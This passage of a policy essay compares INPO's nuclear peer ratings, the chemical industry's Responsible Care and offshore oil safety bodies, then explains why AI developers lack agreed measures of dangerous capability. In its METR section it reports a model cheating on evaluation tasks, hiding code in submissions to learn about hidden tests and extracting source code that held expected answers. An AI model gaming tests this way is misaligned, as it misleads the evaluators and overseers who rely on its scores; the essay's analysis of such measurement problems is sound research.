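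Because a ranking always puts some plant last, a plant can have no scrams, pass all of the NRC's thresholds and still rank as the worst in the country. Its chief executive may then have to face his peers, and he will meet them again because they lend INPO its reviewers and sit on its board.

INPO has ways to deal with chief executives who might keep bad news to themselves. In its 1987 papers, it urged each of them to show the grade to his board of directors. If a plant stays weak over several evaluations, INPO can put it in a "special focus" category, and a panel of INPO and industry executives then reviews its progress. INPO's president can take an unresolved problem to the utility's chief executive and then to the directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it has said would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. As of 2007, it had never suspended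 a member.

The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own collectively. Its members have authorised INPO to show it their evaluation reports, which it checks for anything that affects whether it can insure a plant. Philadelphia Electric gave this permission in November 1984 because NEIL had made it a condition of cover. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account, and Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. Neither gives an amount, so it's hard to say how much a bad grade costs a utility. The threat of losing cover altogether is easier to assess, because few companies would want to run a reactor without it.

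In this arrangement, only the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. INPO can only request a shutdown, and it committed in its 1987 papers to do so if it finds a plant running without an adequate margin of safety. INPO encourages its members to let NRC staff read their evaluation results at the plant, so a utility that ignores INPO has to expect the NRC to find out.

The powers of INPO and the NRC are more closely linked in training. A separate board of five, with at most two members from utilities, accredits each plant's training programmes every four years. The NRC accepts accreditation as meeting its own training requirements, so the board's decisions have legal consequences that an INPO grade lacks. In 2006 the board put twelve programmes at two stations on probation. Both stations made costly improvements and kept their accreditation.

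### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom papers show these pressures over three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988.

INPO had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. It returned a year later, sooner than usual, found much the same problems and rated the plant 5. It had evaluated 44 plants since the previous visit and given only three others that rating. At the exit meeting in January 1986, the company's managers challenged individual findings and won the argument on four or five, which took up most of the discussion. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that even without a fifth of the 431 observations, the plant would still have far more shortfalls than most. Everett replied that his staff had disputed some findings to help INPO improve its inspections, and promised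 that future INPO teams would rate the plant among the best.

By November 1986 INPO had seen enough improvement to raise the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. People interviewed by the company's investigators alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights.

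INPO's reviewers had not discovered the sleeping. They had warned repeatedly about slack supervision and had noticed some staff reading unauthorised material on shift, but they came at arranged times and the plant prepared for them. Engineers from General Electric exposed it. The utility had hired six of them in late 1986 and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. They told the utility's managers what they saw and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC.

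Over the following months INPO and the company disagreed about who was to blame. The company removed operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager, and argued that the problems were limited to Peach Bottom, since its other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. Pate thought the problems came from headquarters. In September 1987 the company's chief operating officer told him that an outside consulting firm had found the problems to be confined to the plant. The next day the firm's president called Pate to say that they came from the corporate organisation, and that he had told the company so weeks earlier.

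The NRC was pressing in the same direction. At a public meeting that month, its chairman, Lando Zech, told Everett and Austin that he was not ready to let the plant restart. A trade newsletter reported that some people in the industry wondered whether he was hinting that the two men should leave their jobs.

INPO gave the plant its second rating of 5 in October. In a January letter, Pate told the directors that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for it, and he recommended bringing in enough outside talent to change how the company ran its reactors. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC, and he provided one for every director.

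Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire after the April annual meeting, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). His successor had spent the previous two years at another utility. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

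The timing suggests that Pate's letter pushed the directors to act, but the NRC's shutdown of the plant also mattered. Everett had had the first rating of 5 for two years, and nobody at headquarters had lost his job over it. Since then, the NRC had shut the plant, which was costing the company a great deal of money every month, and INPO had gone over the chief executive's head. The NRC's order made it urgent for the directors to act. INPO gave them a detailed case, from people who ran reactors themselves, that the fault lay at the top. The directors might have reached that view without INPO, though their own managers were telling them the opposite.

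Peach Bottom is encouraging but limited evidence that INPO's grades can identify a bad plant. INPO put it in a group of only four plants fifteen months before the NRC shut it down. Measuring how well the grades predict trouble would require following the other three plants in that group and the many that received better grades.

### Which came first, reviews or indicators

INPO had evaluated Peach Bottom four times by December 1984, so regular reviews were under way early in the decade. The overall grade for each station grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO prepared a sheet on each station. Most of the sheet covered how fully the station took part in INPO's programmes, but one entry was an assessment of its overall performance, based on past evaluations and the judgement of INPO's team managers and senior staff. The board then decided that INPO should make such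 an assessment after every evaluation and share it privately with the chief executive. Numbered categories came later. INPO's exit paper on Peach Bottom in January 1986 described the plant's category as "marginal", and the one in November 1986 called it category 4.

Reviews came first, then an overall assessment based on judgement. INPO and the industry settled on their shared indicators later, in the mid-1980s.

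Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation of why the utilities submitted to peer ratings. As Reliabilityweb summarises it, industry leaders changed their ways because they believed that a disaster at one plant would seriously affect them all. That belief gave them a motive to start reviewing each other before they had agreed on performance measures.

Peer review may not need agreed indicators. Before INPO had any, it sent out teams, found weak plants and told their chief executives so. This counts against the premise that peers can recognise good safety performance only by measures agreed in advance, at least if "measures" means numbers.

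On another reading, INPO could start reviews without indicators but needed them to rank plants. With only five grades for more than sixty plants, many plants would have tied, so INPO would have needed finer distinctions to show the chief executives a full ranking. An index of indicators could have provided these, but so could a more detailed judgement by INPO's staff. The indicators may also have made low grades harder to dispute. Everett's managers could dispute individual observations, but a count of scrams is much harder to dispute once a manager has accepted the definition.

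The first reading has better evidence. INPO gave chief executives an overall judgement of their plants from 1983, and by October 1987 it was showing them a chart of how many plants held each grade, although the grade definitions contained no indicator values. The second reading depends mainly on when the first ranking was made and what it was based on. Reliabilityweb describes the ranking as the practice of a much later period, when INPO had indicators, which leaves open whether the ranking needed them.

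Two qualifications limit how far the first reading applies elsewhere. The early reviewers had some numbers, because utilities already reported their outages to NERC and their safety events to the NRC. They also had written standards. INPO numbered its 1984 findings by performance objective, and Ellis compares these objectives to an "open book quiz" because the plants helped write them and knew what the reviewers would look for. The industry had therefore agreed in some detail on good practice, though not yet on outcome measures. Its reviewers had also spent their careers doing the same work as the people they reviewed.

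### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid over the core. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten into the steel. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group that has long criticised the NRC, reports that the NRC estimated this came closer to a meltdown than any other US incident since Three Mile Island. The reactor stood idle for two years.

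The NRC's indicators and inspections had given no warning. At a public meeting near the plant in April 2002, the NRC presented its assessment for the preceding year, which placed Davis-Besse among the country's top performers. The owner's root cause report, which the NRC later summarised, dated the start of the corrosion to as early as 1996. A plant can corrode for years without a scram or a forced outage, so its outcome measures will look good until the metal gives way.

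INPO's 2007 account of the affair does not give the grade it had awarded the plant, but a 1994 NRC review offers a clue. After the campaign group Public Citizen pointed to differences between the NRC's and INPO's assessments of Davis-Besse, the NRC compared them and found them in substantial agreement, although they differed in scope and detail. But that was before the corrosion began, and INPO's opinion may have changed by 2002. If INPO kept to its usual cycle, its teams or WANO's would have visited about three times while acid was eating into the vessel head, and none of those visits led the owner to find the hole.

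In 1999 staff at Davis-Besse had to clean deposits off the plant's air coolers nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The owner, FirstEnergy, attributed the deposits' reddish-brown colour to rust in the coolers themselves. The company admitted that its staff had noticed each problem but had not seen what the problems meant together. Experienced reviewers are supposed to be good at connecting such signs, so Davis-Besse was a failure of judgement as well as of indicators.

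The Davis-Besse case also reflected badly on how INPO did one of its main tasks, circulating lessons from one plant to the others. An NRC task force found that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to adequately review relevant experience at other plants. It also found that the NRC had not considered all the information it had when it assessed Davis-Besse. In 2004 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, likewise concluded that the NRC's oversight had not given an accurate picture of safety at the plant.

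INPO wrote a confidential report for its members, and in November 2002 someone leaked it to the New York Times. In *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, a story for an Ohio radio station, Schaefer (2002) reported that INPO traced the damage to a company that had put production ahead of safety, and warned that other utilities might be doing the same.

INPO then changed what its reviewers look at. In 2002 it told every station to review the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for safety regularly, and to find the cause of any abnormal condition it could not readily explain. INPO's teams checked that each station had done so. In 2003 it began separate visits to pressurised water reactors, the type at Davis-Besse, in which specialists examine how a plant controls boric acid corrosion and how it inspects the metal parts most likely to crack. In November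 2004 the industry issued eight principles of safety culture, and the following May INPO based its performance objectives on them. Each evaluation team must now assess the plant's safety culture and discuss it with the chief executive.

These changes gave INPO's reviewers more to examine and judge, but none of them was a new shared indicator. INPO reported in 2007 that stations were finding this kind of damage before leaks occurred, which suggests that the technical visits helped. It offered no similar result for the safety culture reviews. Questions about leadership and trust may be the right ones to ask, but two teams could easily answer them differently, and INPO's pressure on operators now depends partly on such answers.

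### The new reactor companies

INPO's hold over the existing plants remains strong. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. INPO's hold is weaker over the companies now designing small and unconventional reactors. Eight companies in the federal pilot programme had not joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Of these, Oklo hoped to join that year, and three others said they might join an INPO programme at some point. An adviser to one of the three, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors.

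Jeff Place of INPO gave a more favourable count. The supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors, another seven companies had signed confidentiality agreements with INPO, and five more were in early talks. In his view, these made up most of the leading companies in the field. The two accounts are compatible because the pilot programme is only one part of a crowded market. But the companies in talks have promised nothing, and even full participants in the supplier programme mainly share experience. INPO grades operating plants, so a start-up that plans to run its own reactors would come under pressure from ratings only if it later joined as an operator.

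INPO's case to the newcomers is partly commercial. Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple scram at about $10 million. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Companies that have never run a reactor have no such losses to reduce yet. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that they are more likely to see INPO as extra red tape.

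In 2015 Ellis attributed INPO's success to one accident that shook the whole industry, regional utilities that competed little, nearly identical technology and the absence of trade secrets. Several other industries, including offshore oil, had considered the model, but he thought their different conditions made it hard to copy. This suggests a deeper difficulty within the nuclear industry itself, because the new reactor companies compete for the same investors and customers, use a variety of designs and have intellectual property to guard. INPO's founders also made membership compulsory in practice by giving the utilities an ultimatum. As of 2026 nobody had given the start-ups one, though insurers might when the first of them apply for cover.

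The NRC has been planning to inspect power plants less often, and Nieh has defended this partly by saying that the industry's own safety culture is strong. That argument is reasonable for the existing fleet, which INPO's teams visit regularly. It would not hold for a plant whose owner stays outside INPO, because nobody from the industry would be inspecting it in the NRC's place.

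## Self-regulation with weak or unused measures: chemicals and offshore oil

The US chemical industry had good public data on its firms' toxic emissions when it began to police itself in the late 1980s. For at least the next decade, members of its programme cut their emissions no faster than other chemical firms. This suggests that peer self-regulation can fail even when firms have measures of each other's safety.

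### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian chemical makers had devised. Phillips, who later ran the US programme, dates its US adoption to October 1988, while other accounts give 1989.

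Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. These were practice measures. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

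At first only a consultant hired by the association knew how individual members were doing. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the association gradually increased the pressure on members. In 1996 it began giving the names of lagging firms to a committee of its board, and committee members and staff then contacted those firms. Some firms reportedly resigned as a result, though the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of how they carried out the codes, and to circulate the ranking among them.

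Outsiders had reason to doubt the self-assessments. Responsible Care required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group called 192 participating plants with nine questions about those policies. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 percent of the plants responded, and only 17 percent of the respondents answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share the information. By then the association offered voluntary reviews by a team of industry managers and outsiders, but these checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked.

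### The emissions data

Since 1987, US manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory covers plants that account for more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production. Anyone could therefore look up a member's emissions, and the association could have graded its members on them, but neither King and Lenox nor Nash describes it doing so.

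King and Lenox built a grade of this kind themselves. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated, for each branch of the industry and each year, the expected emissions of a plant with a given number of employees. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

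The inventory was only partly an agreed measure. The government had settled what plants must report, but nobody had set a threshold for poor performance, and the choice of toxicity weights was open to dispute. King and Lenox's weights correlated at only 0.43 with a newer set the agency was developing.

Exposure was a bigger problem, because the inventory does not record how much a plant produces. Plants report only the ratio of this year's production to last year's, and they reported even that badly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn in a working version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Both research teams had to use the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. The association was better placed than either team to fix this, since it could have asked its members for production figures in confidence.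 The gaps in the data might have made grading hard, but they do not explain why the association set no target for emissions.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 participating firms from the association in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because these firms were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

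The firms that joined tended to pollute more than others of their size in the same branch of the industry. They had more to gain from the programme's reputation, and it did not exclude them. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in one statistical model. In a second model, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant. That model relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Neither model gave evidence that members improved faster.

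Total emissions from the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. King and Lenox found that the industry's progress sped up after Responsible Care began, but that the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. The industry total alone could therefore have made the programme look like a great success. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, which would be an indirect benefit.

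Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less to lose by joining Responsible Care, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then change, the programme is a more likely cause than the New Jersey politicians. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

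They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of normal progress. In their working version, which covered fewer plants, they found no reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent only in some models. The failure to cut pollution is therefore better established than the increase. King and Lenox feared that membership would reassure regulators and neighbours and that the company would then make less effort, which is one possible explanation for an increase.

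### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. It counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

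This estimate calls for caution. The slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that member plants had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The large benefit appears only after the model adjusts for members being more dangerous to begin with. The model implies that without Responsible Care those plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. A second method, which pairs members with similar non-members, put the benefit at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is less than a quarter as large but still worthwhile if it is right.

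Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to the money companies save by preventing accidents. A company that prevents an explosion avoids liability claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by being more attentive. Cutting toxic emissions tends to require new equipment, and no rule limited several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company could spend a lot and save little. Under Responsible Care, chief executives of leading firms also pressed their slower counterparts at regional meetings to improve safety. Peer pressure may have worked where it matched a company's own interests.

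Even this benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest either that the programme helped only in its early years or that other firms had caught up.

### Reported metrics and outside certification

In 2002 the association overhauled the programme. Phillips gives several reasons, including that performance had levelled off in some areas and that few outsiders gave members credit for taking part. By then, regulations also required most of what the programme did. The share of Responsible Care that went beyond them had fallen from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent in 2002.

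Members now had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems, both at headquarters and at a sample of plants. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and every member had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. The association also began to publish performance data for each company. Arkema, a member, started reporting in early 2004 on measures that included hazardous air pollutants. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Individual Member Company Performance Reporting*, the published figures now include injury rates, transport incidents, water use and chemical releases scored for severity from 0 to 135, but the association does not verify them.

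Two studies of certification compared changes at member plants with changes at other plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions at 821 plants and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that the accident study could have missed a modest improvement, but the two results together make it unlikely that certification made the programme much more effective. They are also some evidence that the published metrics, introduced only a year or so before certification, had little effect, though neither study set out to isolate the metrics' effect.

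Andrew King later became more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that his later research seemed to suggest the reforms had helped, because participants were now more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. The article he cited came out in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it could not have tested the effect of that requirement. The association points to its members' injury record. According to an announcement in BIC Magazine, their recordable injury rate was a third of the rate for the chemical business overall and a fifth of the rate for all manufacturing. Such comparisons do not separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that join and those that do not, which all the earlier studies tried to do.

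### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven workers and causing the largest oil spill in the Gulf's history. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. That record was accurate but had little to do with the risk of a blowout. A survey of Transocean crews a few weeks earlier, cited by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, was a practice measure and gave more cause for concern. In it, 46 percent thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

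Nash records that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, launched a voluntary environmental code in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. In January 2011 the presidential commission that investigated the blowout urged oil companies to go further and create a body that would set safety standards and enforce them on its members. The commission discussed INPO at length as a model, although Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the proposal as modelled on Responsible Care. The commission also argued that the new body should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry.

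The institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation a few months after the commission reported. The Center's members, which include oil companies, drilling contractors and service firms that work in deep water, have agreed to report a common set of indicators. Some are outcome measures, such as deaths, injuries, spills and losses of well control. One practice measure is the share of planned maintenance on safety-critical equipment that a company completes on time. These indicators are better than the injury record that executives celebrated on the Deepwater Horizon, because they include events closely connected to a blowout.

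The Center publishes these figures only for its membership as a whole, without grades or a ranking. A company can compare itself with the average, but outsiders cannot tell which members fall below it. Most of the compulsion comes from the government. Federal rules adopted after the blowout required offshore operators to have a safety management system and to let accredited outside auditors examine it. The Center accredits auditors and shares lessons. It is hard to tell whether the Center has made drilling safer, because blowouts are rare, the federal rules changed at about the same time, and many of the large deepwater companies are members, leaving few similar firms for comparison.

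### The cases side by side

| Body | Agreed measures | Grades | Sanctions | Regulator behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, since the mid-1980s | Private, 1 to 5 | Pressure from peers, directors and the insurer | The NRC, which can close a plant | Large improvement, but no non-members to compare |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Codes of practice; emissions data public but not used for grading | Partial ranking on practices from 2000 | Persuasion; no expulsions | Enforced the law, not the codes | No faster cuts in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
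| Responsible Care after 2002 | Yes, published by company | Certified or not | Tighter on paper | As before | No detectable effect of certification |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Yes, published only as totals | None published | Weak | Requires safety systems and outside audits | Unknown |

The chemical case counts against the idea that missing measures are the main reason peer self-regulation fails. Responsible Care had usable emissions data and did little with them, and when it later published figures for each company, no clear improvement followed. Peers may be unable to discipline each other without agreed measures, but having the measures is evidently not enough.

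Researchers have not been able to give INPO, which looks like the only clear success in the table, the test that Responsible Care failed. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can check whether members improved faster than non-members. The chemical industry's total emissions also fell impressively, and only a comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care members were not improving faster.

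If INPO did do better, we cannot tell why from this comparison, because INPO differs from the other bodies in many ways. King and Lenox emphasise sanctions, which they think have to come from informed outsiders such as the NRC. INPO also grades whole plants after inspecting them, while Responsible Care relied for years on self-reporting by companies. The small number of utilities may also have helped, as may the conditions that Ellis, INPO's former president, credited.

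The bodies' purposes differ too. Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety both belong to trade associations that lobby for their industries. King and Lenox observe that such an association can protect its members by changing public opinion of them rather than their behavior. A separate safety body has less opportunity to protect its members this way.

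## Why developers do not agree on measures of dangerous capability

A scram rate reflects how well people ran a reactor over the past year, whereas a dangerous-capability score measures how much harm someone could cause with a model, whether or not anyone has. A high score therefore indicates a hazard rather than a lapse, and is more like the amount of toxic gas a chemical plant stores than the plant's accident record.

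This makes the scores hard to use for peer rating. Suppose one developer's model can break into most corporate networks, but the company offers it only to vetted customers and monitors how they use it. A second developer's model is half as skilled, but anyone can download it. A ranking by capability would list the first company as more dangerous, although the second may well do more damage. To grade a company's behavior, its peers would also have to measure its safeguards, for instance by timing how long a skilled tester takes to get dangerous help from the public version. They could then use the capability score to judge how strong those safeguards need to be.

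It is also hard to know whether a test has reached the limit of a model's ability. A company that puts little effort into testing gets a low, reassuring score, and its records don't show whether a more persistent tester would have gotten a higher one.

### Five choices in one evaluation

A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network has to choose a task. A hundred short puzzles, each with one software flaw to exploit, are easy to run and give a precise score. An imitation network, in which the model has to find its own way from one machine to the next, is closer to a real attack but takes longer to build and yields fewer results. A model can do well on the puzzles but fail to move through the network.

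Testers choose which version of a model to test and what tools to give it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a test of the public version partly measures refusals. Software called a harness lets the model run commands, read the results and try again, so two testers with different harnesses can get different scores from the same model.

The tester must then decide how much effort to spend on drawing out the model's best performance. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, varied how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model could process in one attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and they saw no sign of a plateau. A tester could reasonably stop at 10 million to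 limit costs, but would not measure the model's full capability.

Testers also have to decide how to score results, such as how to treat repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, one tester may report a success rate of 10 percent. Another may report that an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 0.88. Both figures are correct, but they suggest very different levels of danger.

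Finally, someone has to set the score at which a model counts as dangerous. To set thresholds for scrams, the NRC could chart the record of every US plant or run its risk models. Testers of AI models have no long record of attacks by models with known scores, so they rely mainly on expert opinion about what a real attacker would need.

### Three results for one model

The choice of scoring rule had an extreme effect in June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which METR either knows or has estimated. The horizon measures the tasks' difficulty, and the model may finish them far faster than a person.

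METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

success rate on a task of length *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half. With a horizon of 11.3 hours and *b* set to 1 for illustration, the model would complete 92 percent of one-hour tasks and 22 percent of 40-hour tasks.

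According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness.

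| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate, 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours (a day and a half of work). The estimates differ because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 percent. If METR counts cheating on those tasks as success, the curve has hardly begun to fall by the end of the data, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation. If METR excludes the cheating, it loses all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

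The question resembles the one about manual scrams, which the NRC counts and INPO's early indicator left out. Either rule for scrams gives comparable figures if every plant follows it, and METR likewise has a standard rule that it can apply to every company's models. But a scram is unmistakable, whereas METR has to detect cheating before it can apply its rule, and a model that cheats subtly may get credit for the task. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Two testers using the same rule could therefore get different results.

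The right rule also depends on what the measurement is for. An employer who wants working software can reasonably count an answer copied from the marking scheme as a failure, because the answer is useless to them. But for someone worried that a model might break out of a secure environment, finding hidden source code is evidence of the skill they fear. METR's strict rule could understate that danger, but under the lenient rule the model would get credit for programming it never did.

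METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest danger threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it by judgement after its own indicator, the time horizon, had failed. In an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could support its conclusion with the time horizon, which it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

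OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post before METR could publish it. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that wear out

INPO could track automatic scrams for decades because a scram in 2018 was much the same as one in 1985. Tests of AI models stay useful for a few years at best. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers move to a harder one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test that developers commonly cited in the early years of large language models.

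Models can also see a test's answers during training. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time a leading test of coding ability. Its problems and their solutions came from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained in February 2026 that scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. The company stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same.

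OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the whole set, had faulty marking that rejected correct solutions. This favoured models that had memorised the published solutions, which would have passed, over capable models that had never seen the test and would have lost marks for correct solutions.

Replacing a test makes it possible to distinguish between models again, but the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones. If a company's previous model scored 80 percent on the old test and its newest scored 40 percent on the new one, its peers cannot tell from those scores whether the newest model is more dangerous. Running old models on the new test solves part of the problem, provided the developers still have them and will pay for the work.

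Understanding AI predicts that the gap between what researchers can measure and what people care about will widen as models take on work that lasts weeks or months. The goals of such projects often shift, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Researchers struggle to judge even human workers on these tasks, so there is no ready standard for judging models.

### From a test score to real harm

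A model that answers difficult questions about virology may not help a novice make a virus, because much laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and written tests capture neither. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models help novices in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material.

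In the AI group, 5.2 percent of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. That is about four people against five, so the difference means little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial does not support the idea that models of that period turned novices into competent virologists, but it is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

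This kind of trial measures something much closer to harm than a written test does, but it is slow. By the time the results appeared in 2026, the developers had released newer models, to which the findings may not apply. A developer that must decide within weeks whether to release a model cannot wait for such a trial, so it uses written tests whose relevance is uncertain.

### Thresholds without a common scale

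OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy describing the capabilities at which they will require stronger safeguards. The comparison below uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR was still applying in June 2026, and the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

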